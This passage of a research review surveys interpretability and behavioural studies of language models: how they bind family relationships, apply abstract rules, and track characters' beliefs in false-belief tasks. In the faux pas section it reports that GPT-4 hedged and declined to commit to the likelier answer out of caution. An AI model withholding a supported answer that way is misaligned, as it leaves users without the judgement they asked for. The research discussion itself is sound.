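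Carol usually remained Alice's granddaughter, and other models and settings generally gave the same kind of result. The exceptions were mostly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the two prompts, so that the mosaic combined "Alice has mother Beth" with activations from the family where Carol is the granddaughter, Gemma's answers to two questions followed the donor, but its answer to another followed the original prompt. Llama 3.1 70B also deviated on one question in the first arrangement.

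Replacing the activations made some of Gemma's answers follow the donor. It also made Gemma worse at a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship is the same in both prompts. If Gemma combines relationships in advance, that would explain the drop, because Carol's place from one family would no longer fit Beth's place from the other. A copy of the donor's first link in the replaced activations could explain why some answers followed the donor, but it explains the drop less well.

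Qin and colleagues concluded that models rely mainly on separate links but may also store some combined relationships. They could not explain why a model uses the separate links for some questions and the combined relationships for others.

### A false memory that works in one direction

When a model attends to an earlier word, it uses two sets of numbers computed at that word. *Keys* determine how much attention the word receives, and *values* are the information the model retrieves from it. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?" from a structure like the one above, a model has to find Beth's role from her name, move to her mother's role, and then find the name attached to that role. It therefore needs names in the keys to find Beth's role, and later in the values to retrieve her mother's name.

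Qin and colleagues tested this by removing names from selected keys and values, replacing each with its average over many prompts with different names. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later layers, but not when they remained only in the values of earlier layers and the keys of later layers. The researchers then removed names from as many of the remaining keys and values as they could. In Gemma, they could remove names from all but roughly 200, about 1 percent of the total, before performance began to fall substantially.

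They planted a false memory by replacing the remaining values at Alice's name with the donor's values for Daisy. If the model uses the same stored information in both directions, the answers to "Who is Beth's mother?" and "Who is Alice's daughter?" should change together. If it uses different keys and values to find a role and to find a name, only the answer about Beth's mother should change, because that answer is Alice's name.

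The model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. No family tree allows both answers. General damage would not easily explain this result, because one answer stayed correct and the other changed to the name that Qin and colleagues had predicted.

The one-way effect depends on the form of the question. A model can answer a yes-or-no question by comparing two people's roles, without retrieving a name. When Qin and colleagues replaced Alice's keys with Daisy's, the model answered yes whether it was asked if Beth's mother was Daisy or if Daisy's daughter was Beth.

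Similar edits did not always work in the other settings, possibly because the model had the same information elsewhere. At some stages of the removal procedure, the model could answer using either the keys and values that Qin and colleagues had kept or the ones they had removed. The small set they identified is therefore sufficient for the model to answer, but apparently not necessary.

### Rules that apply to any words

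Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that also separates roles from the things that fill them. Llama 3 70B saw two complete examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and had to finish a third. The researchers chose the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar combinations. The model was right 95 percent of the time. The task is much simpler than the letter-string analogies, but it doesn't require the model to look anything up in an unfamiliar alphabet.

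Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three stages. Attention heads in early layers convert words to roles, A or B. Heads in middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word with that role.

The patching test used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

- fig sky fig, cup owl …
- sky fig fig, owl cup …

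"Cup" is the correct answer to both prompts, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head carries only the word, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should follow the ABB rule and answer "owl". Patching a fairly small number of heads moved the model towards "owl", and these heads were in the layers and at the positions that the theory predicts for the first two stages. Yang and colleagues identified the retrieval heads with another pair of prompts, which followed the same rule but swapped the two words in the unfinished example.

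They then removed the heads one by one, starting with those that had the largest causal effect. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for each of the three types. As a control, they removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, and had to remove nearly all the heads in the model before the probability fell as far. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for the task. It doesn't show that they matter only for this task, because the control heads may do little in general. Testing the same ablations on an unrelated task would help show whether the selected heads are specific to this one.

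The roles were also not perfectly abstract, since RSA showed that the heads in the first two stages grouped prompts mainly by role but kept some information about the particular words. The middle heads were largely the same as those identified by the kind of causal score that Opiełka and colleagues used (the two scores correlated at .82), and in their study those heads depended strongly on format. Yang and colleagues' heads may therefore apply a rule to any words without representing it the same way in every format.

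*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that patching another trained model identified three heads in its first layer that convert words to roles. The heads' attention patterns and RSA results resembled those in large models.

### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often find a brain region with a *localizer*, a pair of conditions that differ in the process of interest. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They then selected the units (individual numbers in the layers' outputs) whose activity was most reliably higher for the sentences.

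They set these units to zero in ten models. With the top 1 percent removed, models that had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" produced nonsense, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Removing only .125 percent of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with a standardised effect of .8, compared with .1 for random units. Localizers for other abilities worked much less consistently. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three models and for theory of mind in only four.

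Hanna and colleagues argue that the language result could have another explanation. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activation may select them because of their size. Disturbing these units can ruin a model's performance on almost any task. A random sample of units will contain few of them, so it is a poor control for this kind of damage. A better control would be units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

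Hanna and colleagues instead looked for *circuits*, the smallest sets of connections that can do a task when activations from a corrupted prompt replace everything else. They measured how much of the original performance a circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

For instance, when a model chooses between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", its performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If this is .8 for the full model, −.7 for the corrupted prompt and .6 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 1.3 of the 1.5 difference between the first two, so its faithfulness is .87. Hanna and colleagues required at least .85. Faithfulness tests whether a whole set of components is sufficient, which removing units cannot show.

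They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. If models had a single language network, the circuits for the five language tasks should overlap heavily. Overlap was measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Its median was only .15 between language tasks, compared with .11 between language tasks and the others. But circuits for one language task performed other language tasks better than they performed knowledge or reasoning tasks, so language tasks may share some mechanisms despite using mostly different connections.

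*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to AlKhamissi's earlier study, had less encouraging results. The researchers tested 11 language models and five that also process images. To find units for theory of mind, they compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. For mathematical reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. They then removed the most active 1 percent of units, the least active 1 percent, or random units.

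Removing the selected units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the *least* active units lowered scores the most. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected with arithmetic lowered scores more than removing those selected with false-belief stories. Twenty stories is a small sample for selecting units, and a better set of contrasts might work, but these units can't reasonably be called a theory-of-mind network.

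The brain studies had stronger support for their labels because, according to *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), economic games and stories about moral intent activate the same brain region as false-belief stories. Researchers could check whether different contrasts also select the same units in a model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) does this for grammar, selecting units separately for each type of agreement by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. It also repeats the key analyses with 0.5 and 5 percent of the units, so the result doesn't depend on a cut-off of 1 percent.

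### Longer prompts and written reasoning

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on closed models, and model size also limits what they can test. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters because their circuit-finding methods couldn't handle larger ones. Patching a few heads or positions is easier, and several of the studies above did it in models with about 70 billion parameters.

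Qin and colleagues found broadly the same organisation in three model families whenever a model could do the task, so it is reasonable to expect something similar in larger models of the same general design. It is less certain that the finding extends to longer prompts. Their prompts had two statements about three people, with each name a single token, and even then models departed from the main pattern on some questions. With dozens of people and many questions about the same family, a model might combine more relationships in advance.

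Models that reason in writing are harder to test. Qin and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so their results concern answers without written steps. If a model first writes that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, it can later retrieve the relationship from that sentence instead of combining the original links. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model may revise its representation of the relationships as it reasons.

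Researchers could test this by planting the false memory about Beth's mother before the model starts to reason and checking whether Daisy appears in the written steps. They could then change the activations for those steps without changing those for the original statements. If the answer matched the changed steps, a map of the original statements would explain only part of how the model reached it.

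## False-belief tasks from behaviour to mechanism

In a false-belief task, a participant has to keep what a character believes separate from what is true. Psychologists use such tasks to test theory of mind. Most researchers who study theory of mind in machines use them too, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers. The results with language models have been in dispute since 2023. More recently, researchers have traced in some detail how a few models get from a simple story about beliefs to the answer.

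### One story and three questions

In the *unexpected-transfer* version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John then comes home. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, describe three questions that go with a story like this:

- The belief question asks where John will look for the cat (in the basket).
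- The reality question asks where the cat is (in the box).
- The memory question asks where the cat was at the beginning (in the basket).

The reality and memory questions check that the participant followed the story. Someone who missed the move would also say that John will look in the basket, but would get the reality question wrong. Someone who forgot where the cat started would fail the memory question, and a wrong answer about John would then be weak evidence that they don't understand beliefs.

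To answer by tracking beliefs, a solver has to represent both locations, identify which is current, and recognise that John did not see the move. It also has to link the old location to John, because Mark has a different belief about the same cat. But simpler rules also give the right answer to the belief question, such as naming the cat's first location or presuming that the character is mistaken. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that theory-of-mind researchers have raised the second rule as a concern about these tasks. The table shows how variants of the story expose these rules.

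| Events, and whose belief the question is about | Correct | First place | Last place mentioned | Presume a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat while John is away (John) | basket | basket | box | basket |
| Mark moves the cat while John watches (John) | box | basket | box | basket |
| Mark leaves the cat alone and puts a ball in the box while John is away (John) | basket | basket | box | box |
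| Mark moves the cat while John is away (Mark) | box | basket | box | basket |

None of the three shortcuts gets all four rows right. A test with only stories like the first row can't distinguish two of the shortcuts from belief tracking.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to 11 language models and compared their results with children's. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories so that the models could not have memorised them. Half were transfer stories, and in the other half a character finds a mislabelled container, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate".

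Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) recount in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski controversially concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

The first version of his study appeared in early 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the best model he had tested. On the cat story, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98 percent. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed the story so that the correct answer was the box, or whatever now held the cat. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the old location.

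| Change to the story | Where does he think the cat is? | Where will he look? |
|---|---|---|
| Both containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The last change is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. A model that keeps track of what each person knows should answer as easily about Mark as about John, while a model that has learned to name the old location will be wrong about Mark. However, all four stories still include a sentence saying that John doesn't know, or that neither man knows, what happened while they were away. This fits badly with the phone call and could lead any reader to choose the old location.

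GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes about the bag of popcorn. It assigned "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent when the bag was transparent and 98 percent when the character could not read the label. But when the story added that she was delighted with the bag because she loved eating what was in it, the model answered "popcorn" in the transparent version. Ullman had at first reported a mistake there too, but traced it to an extra space between two sentences of the prompt, which had made the model favour "chocolate".

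Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, it has probably memorised products rather than learned to multiply, and averaging its scores would hide this. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for people but not for a machine.

### Shortcuts in models, and mistakes in people

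Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. They noticed that Kosinski had written only false-belief stories, so a model could do well by always answering that the character was mistaken. Their set of 183 questions added stories in which the label was accurate and up to four altered versions of each original. They also tested 15 models on five other kinds of material. The models did worse on the altered stories, and on a test of social blunders even the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer would have. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability but relied on shallow shortcuts.

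Both studies assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and people all scored close to 100 percent. To rule out a habit of naming the last location, the researchers also used a control in which the second character moves a different object, as in the third row of the first table. They then gave altered stories like Ullman's to the models and to 757 people. The GPT models did badly again, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

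This result weakens the argument that anyone with a theory of mind would pass, but the models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu and colleagues point out. Some of the altered stories require knowledge of physical objects as well as of minds. A solver who reads that a bag is transparent has to infer that a person looking at it will see popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the models' errors, so some of the failures seem to come from this auxiliary demand rather than from an inability to represent beliefs. This explanation doesn't work as well for the question about Mark, which needs no knowledge of transparency.

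### A failure that came from caution

Strachan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a faux pas test, on which it did worse than people. In each story, a character says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Lisa visits Jill and calls her curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, in this case that the curtains were new, and the correct answer is always no.

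GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 identified the remark as hurtful, but usually replied that the story did not give enough information to tell what the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, they might identify several possibilities without ranking them, or they might rank one answer as the most likely but avoid committing to it.

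The researchers separated these explanations by asking whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation. Its original answer was also defensible, since nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew, but the scoring counted this caution as a failure of social understanding.

But a model that always answers "didn't know" would pass the reworded test too. Llama 2 70B had beaten people on the original version, with a perfect score in all but one run, perhaps for this reason. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, one implying that the speaker didn't know, one neutral, and one implying that the speaker did know, and tested the models and 900 people on them. GPT-4's answers, like people's, shifted in the right direction when the story implied knowledge or ignorance,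 and in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version it answered that it was unsure. Llama 2 70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge, so its better-than-human score on the original test probably came from a bias towards attributing ignorance.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it from making things up. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no access to versions of the model without that training.

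### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in these disputes are long out of date. In 2026, Hou and colleagues tested their 54 models on false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study and compared them with the people who had read the same stories.

| Questions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 98.3% | 77.2% |
| True-belief stories | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| Check questions | 67.3% | 29.6% |

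Models were about 12 points worse on false-belief stories than on true-belief ones, whereas people did almost equally well on both, so reading stories is not the models' only difficulty. Their low score on the check questions is harder to interpret because people got only two thirds of these right. This suggests that the questions or the scoring rules were hard for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

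Presenting the same stories in different ways also changed the results. Average accuracy on the main items ranged from 77.8 to 87.7 percent, and the number of models that got all 14 right ranged from 16 to 34.

The nine largest direct-answer models averaged 7.8 points below people on false-belief stories, but only two of them scored below the human average, and those two account for the gap. The standard stories therefore no longer reveal a weakness in most large open models. However, the stories are public, and Hou and colleagues did not test for contamination.

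*FANToM* (2023) moved false-belief questions from stories to conversations in which some speakers miss part of what the others say. Models of that time did poorly even when they had extra training or wrote out their reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that researchers responded to the early criticism with balanced questions that could not have been in the training data, and that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly above chance on one such test. The survey also describes a benchmark in which models play characters and state their thoughts before each line. Even strong models did worse than people on it, particularly at understanding false beliefs.

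### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Each version ended with a statement about the milk, and the researchers trained linear probes on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

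| Noor sees the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | no | no |
| No | It contains almond milk | yes | no |
| No | It contains oat milk | no | yes |

This design is a good control for a probe. Noor believes half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so a probe can't predict her belief from whether a statement is true. Whether she saw the swap isn't enough to predict it either. The probe needs the combination of the two, so if a linear probe succeeds, the model has probably already combined them.

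Many attention heads contained information about whether the statement was true. The character's belief could be decoded no better than chance from most heads, but with more than 80 percent accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. While the model answered questions, they shifted the heads' activations in the direction that the probe associated with "the character believes this, and it is false". The table shows accuracy on stories about beliefs. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which a model answered both versions correctly.

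| Model and intervention | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the change in Mistral did not come simply from disturbing the heads. A direction learned from these stories also improved Mistral's accuracy on two other kinds of false-belief questions, including predicting what a character will do.

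However, the direction favours statements that are false but that the character believes, which is the correct combination in a false-belief story. Pushing a model that way could raise its score by biasing it towards answers in which the character is mistaken. This is more or less what happened in DeepSeek, where accuracy rose in one version and fell in the other, and the share of scenarios with both answers correct hardly changed. In Mistral that share nearly doubled, which is better evidence that the direction helps the model distinguish the two cases. For both models, the experiment shows that the representation can influence answers, but it doesn't show how the model builds that representation from the story.

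### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used activation patching to trace how Llama 3 70B tracks characters' beliefs. They needed stories in which they could change one element and leave the rest intact, so they wrote their own. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see into the other's container. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt. The model answered 95 percent of such questions correctly, and the researchers ran each patching test on 80 pairs of stories that it could answer.

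They proposed that the model works like a cloakroom, where a numbered ticket on the coat matches one in the owner's pocket:

1. While reading, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first person and Carla the second.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the person and container that go with it. The activations at "coffee" include the marks for second person, second container and second drink.
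3. The question about Carla's cup brings the marks for second person and second container to the end of the prompt. The model looks back for the drink stored with the same marks and retrieves the mark "second drink", but not yet the word.
4. It looks back once more, finds the drink with that mark and retrieves "coffee".

To test the last step, the researchers made another prompt in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the answer to the same question was "tea". They copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the original run. If those activations contain the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

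Each prediction held in a different range of layers. The model answered "beer" when the researchers patched a layer between 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when they patched a layer after 56. The model therefore seems to replace the mark with the word between layers 52 and 56.

To test the stored marks, they used a prompt with the same two sentences in reverse order. They copied the activations at "beer" from one prompt to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". The words were unchanged, but each drink now had the marks of the other position. The model switched its answer to the other drink, most reliably when the activations were copied in layers 33 to 38.

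Another test changed the marks on the people and containers instead. The answer switched only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the drinks also picked up the new marks, so the two halves of each ticket still matched and the answer stayed the same. The theory predicts both results.

### When one character can see the other

In the stories so far, the characters know only about their own actions. The researchers next added a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know about the coffee. They proposed that the model marks this relation at that sentence and later uses the mark to look up information about Carla.

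In the patching test, Bob could not see Carla in the original story but could in the other. The researchers checked at which layers a patch changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither was enough alone, but patching both together worked. This would be expected if the model has already made two copies of the mark by then and needs them to match.

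Exactly what the model retrieves is still uncertain. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the sentence about seeing to earlier sentences, the model answered less accurately. They suspect that the model retrieves Carla's mark, but two characters are too few to confirm this.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They also ran some of the tests on stories like Noor's from BigToM, an existing benchmark, and the steps took place in similar layers of Llama 3 70B. But the activations that carried the marks differed substantially between the two sets of stories, so a researcher who finds them in one set can't assume they will be the same in the other. They call this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories did not allow every test.

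The models had more trouble with stories that had three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could still answer when no character saw any other, and Qwen used the same mechanism, but none could reliably answer when the story specified who could see whom.

### What belief tracking in a short story establishes

The patching tests rule out several shortcuts for these stories. A model that named the last drink mentioned, or the drink that usually goes in a cup, would not have switched its answer as the theory predicted. The tested model's success also doesn't depend on remembering a famous story, since the mechanism uses order marks that work for any names and drinks.

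It is less clear that most of the mechanism is about beliefs. In the basic stories nobody holds a false belief, and Bob knows nothing about Carla's cup. The same lookups would answer the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", and they resemble what Qin and colleagues found in family trees, where models also kept a person's place separate from the name. Only the step that uses the sentence about seeing depends on what one character knows about another's actions. Even for that step, it would be useful to have a control like the false-photograph story, in which a camera replaces Bob and records Carla's actions. If the model handled the camera in the same way, "tracking who has access to what information" would be a better description than theory of mind. People may do something similar, so the ability would be no less real, but it would be less certain that "theory of mind" is the right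 name for it.

The evidence also comes only from stories that the models answered correctly, with instructions that spelled out when a character has a belief. In open conversation, nobody states such a rule or announces who can see whom. A model might have the mechanism but not use it there, or use it and fail because too many people are involved. Looking for the lookbacks in long conversations, and checking whether they break down when the model makes a mistake, would help distinguish these possibilities.

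### Do these tests measure the right thing?

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches them by the same computation. Kosinski's result supports the first claim, while Ullman's results on altered tasks are evidence against the second, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation. They compare a model that passes only the standard test to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test that psychologists use to study self-recognition in animals and children, even though it doesn't recognise itself.

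They also warn that a test can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers of a closed model might add published failures to its training data, which would raise its score without changing how it works. Conversely, a written story can suggest things that a puppet show would not. Readers told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam must rely on the label.

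Prakash and colleagues' work is the kind of evidence that Hu and colleagues ask for, but it can't settle whether models compute beliefs as people do, because psychologists don't agree on how people do it. On one long-standing account, people reason backwards from actions to the beliefs and desires that would produce them. Most false-belief stories don't test this, since they state what the character saw. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues list for comparison, GPT-4 answered both versions correctly in 97 percent of scenarios when it had to infer a belief from what the character saw, but in only 40 percent when it had to infer it from what the character did. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap may have closed since, but its scores clearly show that a model can do well on the first kind of inference and poorly on the second.

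Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. They argue that we can take for granted that the first informs the second in people, but not in language models.

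Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, here the average reward per round lost by not making the best response. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response to this partner wins every round, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the partner's move correctly 92 percent of the time but had a regret of .86, only slightly better than random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been .12. Mixtral 8x7B predicted 97 percent of moves correctly and had a regret of .54. A simple program that counts past moves had a regret of .08.

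These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may well beat such a partner easily. One could also argue that the models understood their partner but chose their moves badly, which is a problem of decision-making. Riemer and colleagues would answer that the purpose of theory of mind is to adapt to others, and that a developer who sees only the prediction score will expect an ability that the system doesn't show in use. GPT-4 had a milder version of the same problem in Strachan and colleagues' tests. It could say which explanation was likelier, but it didn't commit to that explanation unless the question asked for a likelihood. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of functional theory of mind, extends this kind of testing to embodied agents.

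Researchers could also combine the two lines of work, without asking the model what John believes. Suppose that John comes home and asks an assistant for help getting the cat ready for the vet, without mentioning where it is. An assistant that tracks his belief should tell him that the cat is now in the box. Researchers could then patch the sentence that says whether he saw the move. A model that uses this information should mention the box when he missed the move and have less reason to when he saw it.
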